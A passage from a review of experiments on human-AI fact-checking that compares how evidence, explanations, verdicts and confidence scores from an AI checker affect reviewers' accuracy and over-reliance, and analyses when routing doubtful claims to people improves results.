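| Search results and evidence | 73.3%* | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence and explanation | about 69–71% | about 53–57% |
| Search results, evidence, explanation and confidence | about 69–71% | about 53–57% |
| Verdict | about 69–71% | about 53–57% |
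| Verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 53%* |
| Search results, evidence, explanation and verdicts | 69.8% | about 43%* |
| Search results, evidence, explanation, verdicts and confidence | about 69–71% | about 46%* |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | about 58% |

Only search results with evidence raised overall accuracy significantly. One figure caption gives the unaided group's accuracy as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, which would shrink the gain from six points to four. The lower number is probably right, because it appears several times in the text and fits the group's results on the two kinds of sentence.

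Evidence helped mainly where the checker was right. On those sentences, reviewers' accuracy rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. Where the checker was wrong, accuracy went from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could be chance but shows no sign of harm. The quotations on those sentences came from runs that had ended in the wrong verdict, so reviewers could evidently read them without repeating the checker's mistake.

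Search results alone did little to improve accuracy, and reviewers took longest with them. Reviewers worked faster when the selected quotations were added, even though there was more on the screen, so much of the benefit may come from the selection. The difference in accuracy between these two groups was not significant. Reviewers were slower with each of the nine displays than with no help.

### Is the benefit of evidence real?

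The evidence group's lead over the unaided group has a p-value of 0.023, which looks convincing for a single comparison. But there were nine displays, and each had a chance to beat the baseline by luck. If none of them had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would do this well about 19% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.023)^9\approx 0.19$$

The true figure is somewhat lower because all nine comparisons share a baseline, but a simple correction for nine comparisons would still require a p-value below about 0.006. Evidence also did significantly better than only two of the other eight displays, the one showing a verdict with confidence and the one showing two opposed outputs.

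Bridgers's talk makes the experiment slightly more credible. She had already described comparing verdicts, search results, cited evidence and debate, and splitting the results by whether the checker was right, so the team did not invent these comparisons after seeing the data. But she did not predict which display would work best.

The researchers also ran a similar comparison with new reviewers, offering them a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Accuracy was 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without help. The difference was in the same direction as before, but it was smaller and not significant (p = 0.35), and the two groups worked a week apart. Both results most likely reflect a modest benefit for inexperienced reviewers, but neither rules out a benefit of zero.

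### Explanations and verdicts together

The evidence of harm is stronger. When the checker was wrong, reviewers who saw explanations and verdicts along with the search results and evidence were right on only about 43% of sentences, compared with 61.5% for unaided reviewers. This difference meets Jain and colleagues' strict definition of over-reliance and, with p below 0.001, remains significant after correction for nine comparisons. The same group was right on about 88% of the sentences that the checker got right, so its overall accuracy still looked respectable, at 69.8%.

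Neither warnings nor a cash bonus prevented over-reliance on the checker. The tutorial said that the checker was still learning and told reviewers to be critical of it, and an on-screen label warned that its output could be misleading. On sentences that the checker got wrong, the bonus raised unaided reviewers' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, but reviewers who saw explanations and verdicts scored only about 40%. Over-reliance was therefore at least as large in the repeat, while the benefit of evidence shrank.

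The earlier experiments left open whether the verdict itself causes most of the over-reliance. In these groups, it doesn't seem to cause it alone. When the checker was wrong, reviewers who saw a verdict without an explanation were right about 55% of the time, as were those who saw an explanation without a verdict. Neither drop from 61.5% was statistically significant. The large drop came when reviewers saw both. Perhaps an explanation gives people a reason to accept a verdict they would otherwise have questioned, while the verdict removes any doubt about what the explanation implies.

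Adding a confidence score to a bare verdict did not prevent over-reliance. The over-reliance in this condition was just significant (p = 0.042) and would not be significant after a correction for nine comparisons. Reviewers saw scores such as "low (65%)" and had instructions to treat the percentage as the chance that the checker's verdict was right. Every score on these 280 sentences was 62% or lower, so people relied too much on the checker even though its stated confidence was low.

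No group saw search results, evidence and a verdict together without an explanation. A designer might well choose that combination, but the experiment doesn't show whether its results would be closer to those for evidence alone or to those for the full output.

### Two opposed arguments

In the debate condition, reviewers saw two full outputs, one ending in "accurate" and the other in "inaccurate". This was possible because the checker had usually produced both verdicts in its 50 runs. Reviewers in this group were right 64.9% of the time, slightly but not significantly less often than reviewers without help. They didn't over-rely on the checker, but they made poor use of it when it was right.

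Jain and colleagues don't treat this as a fair test of debate. They had not trained the model to argue for both sides, and the two outputs together were twice as long as the next longest display, so reviewers may have stopped reading. The outputs also lacked the rebuttals found in a debate over several rounds. The result is still evidence against simply printing a model's two conflicting answers side by side and leaving the reviewer to decide between them.

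### Why the best display depends on the sentences

On sentences where the checker was more confident, some of the fuller displays beat evidence alone. The formula from the earlier experiments for comparing two displays explains why. Compared with evidence, the display with explanations and verdicts gained about 8 points when the checker was right and lost about 21 when it was wrong. The two give equal accuracy when the checker is right on a proportion

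$$p^*=\frac{21}{21+8}\approx 0.72$$

of the sentences. The corresponding figures were about 70% in Si and colleagues' experiment and 74% in Irons and colleagues', with different people, tasks and models. The close match is partly luck, since all three estimates are rough. On the 280 low-confidence sentences the checker was right 60.5% of the time, which favours evidence. Over the whole set it was right 87.7% of the time, which favours explanations and verdicts.

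Where the checker was confident, it was more accurate on its own than any group of reviewers. When sentences were not routed by the checker's confidence, reviewers who had its help did better than those who didn't, but still did not match it. An organisation that cares only about accuracy would leave the confident cases to the checker, so the choice of display matters mainly for the doubtful ones. Jain and colleagues also tried sending sentences to reviewers with different displays depending on the checker's confidence, but this was no more accurate than using a single display.

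### Routing with evidence, and the effect of practice

The ten groups were too small to give reliable majority votes on each sentence, so the researchers recruited another group to use search results with evidence, this time letting everyone from the earlier waves take part. On the 280 sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority 84.5%. Using this majority's verdicts for those sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, from 89.3% with the unaided reviewers of the first wave (p = 0.001).

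Jain and colleagues present the increase as the combined benefit of routing and evidence. However, the two sets of reviewers differed in more than what they saw, as a comparison with unaided reviewers from a still later wave makes clear:

| Reviewers | Ratings per sentence | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, no help | 5.5 | 89.3% |
| Later wave open to past participants, with evidence | 6.4 | 91.3% |
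| Final wave, no help | 3.6 | 90.3% |

By the final wave, unaided reviewers had gained one point of the two-point increase without seeing any evidence, and with fewer ratings per sentence to average out their mistakes. The remaining point, about 19 sentences, could be due to the evidence, the extra ratings or chance. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the evidence group's high score.

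The final wave is a fairer test because the groups with and without help worked at the same time. Evidence added little or nothing for these reviewers. With the best threshold for each group, routing reached 90.7% accuracy with evidence and 90.4% without help, a difference of about six sentences in 1,918. On the sentences that routing sent to people, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.65).

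This time, the full display, with explanations, verdicts and confidence, made reviewers less accurate overall. Individual reviewers who saw it were right on 70.0% of the 280 sentences, compared with 74.1% for those without help (p = 0.004). In the ten-condition wave, reviewers with the same display had done slightly better than the unaided group. The change makes sense if reviewers kept following the checker, because copying all its verdicts would make them right on 60.5% of these sentences, and people who are more accurate without help lose more by copying.

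Unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole test set between the first wave and the last. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, but more capable or motivated reviewers may also have been more likely to come back, and returning reviewers might have remembered some sentences. Whatever the cause, a display that helps newcomers may be useless to better reviewers. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" for this reason and suggest building assistants that teach reviewers as well as help them.

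Jain and colleagues state in their abstract that an AI assistant further improves human accuracy and that search results and evidence encourage more appropriate trust. They do not mention there that the improvement in accuracy disappeared in the final wave. The finding about trust is better supported, since reviewers given only evidence showed no sign of over-reliance in the ten-condition wave or in the repeat with a bonus.

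### Correct labels from human judges

All these accuracy figures depend on human labels. If the trained labellers and the online reviewers made the same mistake, for example by trusting the same popular but wrong web page, the scoring would count the reviewers as right and the checker as wrong even if the checker had found the truth. Correcting one such label would take a point from the reviewers and give one to the checker. The reviewers led by about 30 sentences on the low-confidence set, so correcting about 15 such labels among the 280 would erase their lead.

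That would be about 5% of the labels, on sentences that are probably harder than average to label. Jain and colleagues checked some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate, but don't give an error rate. Using three trained labellers for each sentence should have removed many individual slips, but not the mistakes that most people would make. The checker also learned from human demonstrations, so it may share some of those mistakes, which would reduce the bias against it.

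This problem affects comparisons between displays less, because the same labels apply to every group. It would take far more wrong labels to overturn the finding that explanations with verdicts misled reviewers. The checker would have to have been right on many of the sentences counted as its mistakes, and reviewers would have to have been right to follow it.

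## Dividing cases between checker and human: theory and tests

Routing some claims to human reviewers can make the results more accurate than the checker's alone, even if the reviewers are less accurate than the checker overall, as long as they are more accurate on the claims they receive.

### The arithmetic of routing

Let r be the share of claims that go to reviewers. On that share, the reviewers are right with probability h, and the checker would have been right with probability c. On the claims it keeps, the checker is right with probability k. The checker alone would score (1 − r)k + rc, and the divided system scores (1 − r)k + rh. The claims that the checker keeps cancel out, which leaves

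$$\text{gain} = r\,(h-c)$$

As a check, Jain and colleagues' reviewers led by 10.8 points on 280 of 1,918 sentences, and 0.146 × 10.8 is about 1.6 points.

The gain is a product, so it is small unless both factors are large. A 10-point lead on a tenth of the claims adds one point. Sending more claims to reviewers raises r but usually lowers h − c, because the checker is more confident about the extra claims. Accuracy peaks when the reviewers' lead on the next claim reaches zero. The last few claims before that point add almost nothing but take as long to review as any others, so an organisation that pays for reviewers' time should stop earlier. If a review costs 50 cents and an extra correct label is worth $10, a claim should go to a reviewer only when the expected lead on it is at least five points.

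Perfect routing would send reviewers exactly the claims that the checker gets wrong and the reviewers get right. The gain in accuracy over the checker alone can't exceed the share of such claims. If the checker errs on 10% of claims and reviewers are right on 40% of those, routing can add at most four percentage points.

### Why confidence and different errors both matter

Jain and colleagues attribute their gain to two conditions. The checker's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, and the reviewers' accuracy fell less than the checker's on the doubtful sentences. An invented example shows why routing needs both. A checker judges 1,000 claims and has high confidence in 800 of its verdicts. Two reviewers are equally accurate overall:

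| | Checker | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 800 confident claims | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Correct on the 200 doubtful claims | 60% | 75% | 55% |
| Correct overall | 84% | 75% | 75% |
| System's accuracy if this reviewer takes the doubtful claims | | 87% | 83% |

Reviewer A finds the doubtful claims no harder than the others and adds three points. Reviewer B struggles with the same claims as the checker and lowers the system's result by one point. A reviewer and a checker can make the same errors because a subject is obscure or a popular web page is wrong. They also make the same errors when the reviewer copies the checker's verdict, in which case h equals c and the gain is zero. Giving the reviewer passages from the checker's own search can have a similar but weaker effect, because the reviewer doesn't see what the search missed.

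If the checker's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 200 claims it marks as doubtful are a random sample, and its accuracy on them is 84%. Even Reviewer A is nine points less accurate, so routing those claims to Reviewer A lowers overall accuracy by 1.8 points.

Calibration alone does not prevent this. A checker that is right 84% of the time and assigns 84% confidence to every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no basis for choosing which claims to route. Its confidence also has to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Calibration then helps a designer set the threshold, because the checker's confidence can be compared with the reviewers' expected accuracy. If a checker assigns 90% confidence to verdicts that are right only 60% of the time, it will keep claims that should have gone to Reviewer A.

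### Experiments in which people see every case

In most experiments on human-AI teams, a person sees the AI's output on every case and makes the final decision, so the cases aren't divided between them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, more than 95% of them with this arrangement. On average, the combination did better than the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI.

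People and the AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when it was better. On tasks that involved choosing between set options, such as labelling a claim, the average loss from combining them was 0.27.

Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis includes experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, because nobody assigned skill at random, but it favours routing cases between the AI and people. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that people may still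 be stronger on doubtful cases, so help is more likely to be useful there.

The pattern found with older AI systems also appears with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, which covers almost entirely different studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found that humans working with AI fell short of the better of the human alone or the AI alone by 0.35. This figure comes from the minority of results that measured the AI alone.

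Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures. Explanations were associated with gains in studies that told participants the right answers, and with losses in studies that didn't. People may need that feedback to learn when to trust an explanation. However, this is a comparison between different studies, and few of them gave feedback.

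### Automating the search or the decision

Research on automation that predates chatbots gives a reason to expect that showing reviewers evidence is safer than giving them verdicts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A machine can do all, some or none of each. In a checker, searching acquires information and choosing passages begins the analysis. The verdict is a decision, and deleting an unsupported claim carries it out.

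Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing part of it. A reviewer who has only passages must compare them with the claim to reach an answer, while one who has a verdict can answer without reading any passages.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea by combining 18 experiments. The paper treats automation as greater when it reaches later stages or does more within a stage. Greater automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information. For fact-checking, this predicts that showing a verdict will save more effort than showing evidence, but do more damage when the checker is wrong. The experiments with passages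 and explanations mostly fit that prediction.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Comparing one sentence with three quotations is probably simple enough for the theory to apply, but checking a long medical report may not be.

Routing goes further than any of these displays because reviewers never see the claims the checker is confident about. This keeps them from becoming complacent about those claims, but it also means they can't catch the checker's mistakes on them.

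### A rule for choosing which cases to automate

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), developed a method for deciding which cases to automate and what to tell people about the rest. In their framework, the AI gives each statement a calibrated probability x of being true, and V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x.

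An AI that decides alone calls a statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when it is below. It is therefore right with probability max{x, 1−x}. The rule is to automate a case when

$$V(x) < \max\{x,\,1-x\}$$

and otherwise to show x to a person, who decides. These are some values from the first stage of their fact-checking experiment:

| Probability shown | AI alone correct | People shown the probability correct | Who should decide |
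|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

A person who used the probability well would never do worse than the AI, because they could match it just by copying its answer. Where V(x) is below the AI's accuracy, people must be giving too little weight to the AI and too much to their own judgement.

With the rule in place, the expected accuracy of the whole system is

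$$\int_0^1 \max\{V(x),\,x,\,1-x\}\,dF(x)$$

where F describes how often the AI gives each probability. A designer who has measured V once can predict the accuracy of many policies without a new experiment. One such policy replaces exact probabilities with a vaguer message. If people see "50%" for a mixture of statements at 40% and 60%, their predicted accuracy is V(0.5) instead of the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). The vaguer message loses accuracy if the curve bends upwards, but costs nothing if the curve is flat.

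The framework assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, not on its wording or anything else about the AI's information. It therefore treats two statements assigned a 70% probability as identical, even if a decisive quotation exists for only one of them.

### Five ways of dividing the work

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements from FEVEROUS, a dataset that annotators wrote from Wikipedia text and tables. After cleaning, it contained 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Participants saw a statement, the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, and a link to a Google search, then used a slider to give their own estimate. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with their accuracy. After each statement they learned the right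 answer.

In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's probability on screen, and the researchers estimated V from these judgments. People were more accurate than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and less accurate outside that range. The researchers used the curve to design the second-stage policies. They added their plans to a public registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), at the end of August, before the second stage began. In September, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies.

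| Policy | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 |
| People judge everything, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| People judge everything, with one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 |

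The times are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time. People without its probability did only 3.5 points better than someone who called every statement true.

Dividing the cases beat full automation by 1.6 points, a statistically significant difference. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others added only 0.2 points (p = 0.44). The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 points or more, so a small benefit remains possible. The benefit was so small because the curve V is nearly flat across the doubtful range, where a probability close to 50% gives a person little information.

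A more elaborate system could ask people for probabilities and combine them statistically with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best such combination would reach 75.3%, only 0.4 points above the best policy they tested. Better ways of combining answers would therefore have fixed few of the remaining errors, most of which came from what the people and the AI didn't know.

The first-stage curve predicted the accuracy of all five policies to within 1.6 points. Its largest error was for people who did not see the AI's probability, who did better than predicted. A likely reason is that statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people. Human and AI errors overlapped a little, but not enough to make routing useless.

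The finding that showing the AI's prediction adds almost nothing does not apply to showing evidence. Participants saw only a number, and the AI had retrieved no passages to show them. A probability of 52% doesn't help a reader judge a statement, but a quotation about it might settle the question. Participants could also look for evidence themselves, and in the first stage they reported using outside sources for 64% of statements. To test evidence with this method, researchers would have to measure a second curve, for people who see selected passages, and see how far it rises above the first in the doubtful range.

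### Following the AI too little and too much

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people under-respond to AI, while several of the earlier experiments found over-reliance. The findings look contradictory, but the same people can do both. Imagine 100 statements on which the AI is 90% confident and right 90 times:

| | Correct where the AI is right (of 90) | Correct where the AI is wrong (of 10) | Total |
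|---|---|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| People with the AI | 83 | 3 | 86 |
| Copying the AI | 90 | 0 | 90 |

These invented people score 86 with the AI's help, but they would have scored 90 by copying its answers, so they under-respond by Agarwal and colleagues' standard. They also get only three of the AI's ten mistaken cases right, compared with seven when they work alone, which is over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' definition. V(x) combines the cases the AI gets right and wrong, so it would reflect the total of 86 but not the drop from seven to three.

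The experiments also differed in their cases and displays. The under-response appeared where the AI's confidence was high, so overruling the AI was usually a mistake. Jain and colleagues found over-reliance on the AI for low-confidence sentences, mainly among reviewers who saw an explanation as well as a verdict. A bare probability may be easier to dismiss because it comes with no reasons.

Participants in the probability experiment erred mostly by trusting their own judgement too much. When they said they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. In a statistical model of their judgements, removing the excess weight they put on their own information raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI added 0.1. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. Feedback after every statement did not eliminate the overconfidence,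 so feedback may help less when the AI gives no explanation to learn from.

Professionals may make different mistakes. Interviewed for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring described an experiment in which radiologists judged their own information well but gave the AI too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its prediction made them less accurate.

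A designer might try to offset under-response by exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example by showing 100% whenever the real figure is at least 75%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would give 74.7% accuracy if people kept taking the numbers at face value. Once people learned to discount them, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% expected from showing the real probabilities. Automating the confident cases is simpler, because nobody can then overrule the AI on them.

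### Routing across a wider range of tasks

In a paper from May 2026, Xu and colleagues tested routing on 1,886 items from nine datasets, including expert science questions, long stories, factual questions and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and 420 online workers gave three to five answers per item. They dropped one dataset of factual questions from the routing test because the model was right on 98% of them, and used part of the rest to set thresholds. On the remaining 952 items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%.

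The gain of 0.4 points is about four of the 952 items, and the true gain could easily be zero. Xu and colleagues picked the best of three rules by their results on those same items, and they estimate that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect.

The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The actual rule achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain. Routing probably could not have captured all of that 8.9%, because many items were multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions that people can get right by luck.

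The deception transcripts met one condition but not the other. In one set, people noticed attempts to coax out an email address, while the model detected suspicious links, so their errors differed in a useful way. But the model's confidence was no higher when it was right about deception than when it was wrong, so a rule based on confidence could not identify which transcripts to send to people. Routing worked better on factual questions that required a search, raising accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, a gain of three questions out of 180.

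Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the items the model was least confident about. They showed the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| | People without help | People shown two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 items | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The rise where the model was wrong could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but it does not meet the stricter definition, because people did no worse on those items than without help. The two answers mainly helped people recognise a right answer the model had already found.

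That kind of help adds little to accuracy under routing. The model alone scored 37.7% on the 122 items, which make up about 13% of the test set, and people with help scored 0.6 points higher. By the routing formula, the whole system gains less than 0.1 points, even though human accuracy rose by ten points.

The checker and the human can also divide the work within each case. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams did better, relative to the stronger of the two alone, when each handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031), though the analysis was exploratory. Xu and colleagues had the model split each item into about nine subtasks and ask people for help with those it was unsure of. On 20 factual questions, majority accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On the 17 deception transcripts, every final answer was wrong. The model had written subtasks about the topic of the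 conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

### What stronger models leave for people to do

A better checker has fewer doubtful cases, and people's advantage over the checker on those cases tends to shrink. These are the two factors in the routing formula, so if both halve, the gain from routing falls to a quarter.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of their statements. They kept the human curve V(x) from 2024 and changed only the AI's probabilities.

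| AI | AI alone | People judge everything, with its probability | Best division of cases | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

Before rounding, the gain from dividing the cases falls from 2.3 points with GPT-4o to 0.4 with Sol and web search. People still receive about one statement in seven, but their average accuracy lead over the AI on those statements drops from about five points to about three. Most of these statements are near the edge of the doubtful range, where a person and the AI are almost equally accurate. For every 1,000 statements, people would review 139 to add about four correct answers. A review took about 44 seconds in the experiment, so each extra correct answer would require about 25 minutes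 of review.

When the AI was GPT-4o, requiring a person to make every decision was slightly more accurate than using the AI alone. With Sol and web search, it would lower accuracy by more than three points, because people would overrule too many correct predictions.

These are predictions, since nobody judged statements while seeing Sol's probabilities. Statements that leave Sol unsure even after a web search may also be unusually hard for people, in which case people would contribute even less. But people might learn to defer to a better AI, which would reduce the disadvantage of having them decide everything.

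The method of asking may also have lowered Sol's accuracy. The researchers had Sol state a probability in words, but they calculated GPT-4o's from the likelihood it assigned to the words "true" and "false". When they asked GPT-4o to state a probability instead, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%.

Wrong labels add further uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to incorrect or ambiguous labels. If that proportion held for all of Sol's apparent errors, its real error rate would be about 5% instead of 14%. Faulty labels also pull calibrated probabilities towards 50%, so the correct share of cases to send to people may be lower than 13.9%.

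Better models reduce the value of evidence displays in the same way. Suppose selected passages raised people's accuracy on the doubtful statements by six points, about as much as they helped the inexperienced reviewers in Jain and colleagues' ten-condition test. If the division of cases stayed the same, the whole system's accuracy would rise by about 2.7 points with GPT-4o but only 0.8 with Sol and web search.

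## Experiments with verdict labels, warning marks and claim-to-source links

Besides passages, explanations and bare probabilities, researchers have tested verdicts attached to news headlines, AI reasoning laid out in steps, answers labelled with the AI's confidence, and links from each claim to its source. Several of these experiments measure how much people trust a text rather than whether they find its errors, and a reader can become suspicious of a report without correcting any of its mistakes.

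### Verdicts on news headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political news stories, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks written by humans, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could click a button to reveal ChatGPT's fact-check.

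The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be chance, and the button made almost no difference. Yet ChatGPT had flagged 90% of the false headlines:

| ChatGPT's judgement | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
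| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The human fact-checks help to explain why this wasn't enough. They raised belief in true headlines by about 16 points but hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT did well on the false headlines but confirmed only three of the true ones.

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points. ChatGPT often wrote that a story was possible but that it had no information about it, and readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. DeVerna and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and with only two headlines in the uncertain group, something particular to those stories could explain the rise.

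ChatGPT's answers contained more information than readers could use. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%. But 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. Someone who believed every headline except those ChatGPT called false would have been right on 34 of 40, or 85%. Nobody told readers that "unsure" usually meant "true" for these headlines, and it might not for a different set.

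The experiment doesn't show that people respond better to human authors. The human fact-checks presumably confirmed many more of the true headlines, so they differed from ChatGPT's in accuracy as well as authorship. People also knew when a fact-check came from ChatGPT, but those who saw the human ones were told only that they would get fact-checking information.

People who chose to reveal ChatGPT's fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones ChatGPT had correctly flagged as false. The fact-checks may not have caused this, because people may have been more likely to click on stories they already found believable.

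### Chatbots that search the web

A newer model gave much better results. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...* (He, Horne and Nevo, July 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans and a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1 with web search. Each person rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with the chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbot began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, then gave its reasons with links to sources. It correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the chatbot version and the experiment.

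| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct one raised it. People followed wrong verdicts even though they could see the sources and ask as many questions as they liked. A wrong verdict raised trust in a false headline less than a correct one lowered it, so people may have resisted some of those mistakes.

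With these figures it is possible to estimate how accurate such a chatbot must be to help. Suppose it gives a definite verdict on every headline and is right on a proportion q of both the true and the false ones. In the first experiment, the gap between trust in true headlines and trust in false ones would change by

$$q\,(0.93+0.78)-(1-q)(0.96+0.45)=3.12q-1.41$$

The gap widens if q is above about 45%. At 90% accuracy, the gap grows by 1.4 points. This assumes people would react the same way to a less accurate chatbot, and that the headlines it got wrong were otherwise like the rest.

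Accuracy probably isn't the only reason these results are better than ChatGPT's in 2024. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbot had instructions to cite such sites where possible, so it could often pass on a fact-check that a human had already written. Participants also had to discuss each headline with the chatbot, while those in DeVerna and colleagues' study only had text to read.

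Neither of these two experiments had a control group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot. Rating a headline again can't by itself explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after another, but people may have changed their ratings partly because they thought the researchers expected it. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) did include a control group, whose beliefs moved towards the facts by an average of 0.10 points, compared with 0.35 points among people who received personalised replies from an AI bot. A small part of a before-and-after change may therefore happen without any AI, but most of the change among people who received the bot's replies did not.

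The chatbot in He, Horne and Nevo's experiments had left-leaning and right-leaning versions, which searched different news outlets. Both versions changed people's trust whatever their politics, with a small exception when the chatbot with the opposite leaning gave a verdict on a true headline that was unwelcome to the reader. When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning version was slightly less accurate, so people who choose a chatbot that matches their politics can end up getting, and following, more wrong verdicts.

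### The AI's reasoning in steps

A checker that splits a claim into parts can show its answer for each part, which in principle lets a reviewer find the exact step that went wrong. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 233 people with ten claims from FEVEROUS. The AI used GPT-3.5 to split each claim into three parts and a smaller model to judge the parts against Wikipedia passages. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI's final verdict was right on seven of the ten.

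All participants read the passages and made a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict, then could change their answer. One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw the three steps and the AI's answer to each. A third group saw the same information but first had to judge each step themselves, and a fourth also had to rate how useful each passage was. The figures below for the group of seven claims and the group of three are averages of the published results for each claim.

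| Group | Correct where the AI was right (7 claims) | Correct where the AI was wrong (3 claims) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Verdict and steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Verdict and steps, after judging each step | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| The same, with ratings of the passages | 74% | 32% | 62% |

People scored 66% on average, below the AI's 70%, but the group that saw only the verdict scored slightly higher than the AI. More detail and more work were both associated with lower accuracy.

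The groups in the first two rows saw the same passages and the same verdict, but only one also saw the AI's reasoning steps. When people started with the right answer and the AI then gave the wrong one, 73% of the verdict-only group kept their answer, compared with 47% of those who also saw the steps. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues found no such effect when they added explanations to verdicts, but the Google DeepMind experiment found the most over-reliance when people saw both a verdict and an explanation. Steps may be especially persuasive because most of them can be right even when the verdict is wrong. For two of the three claims that the AI misjudged, it made a mistake on only one step, so readers who checked the other two steps would have found nothing wrong.

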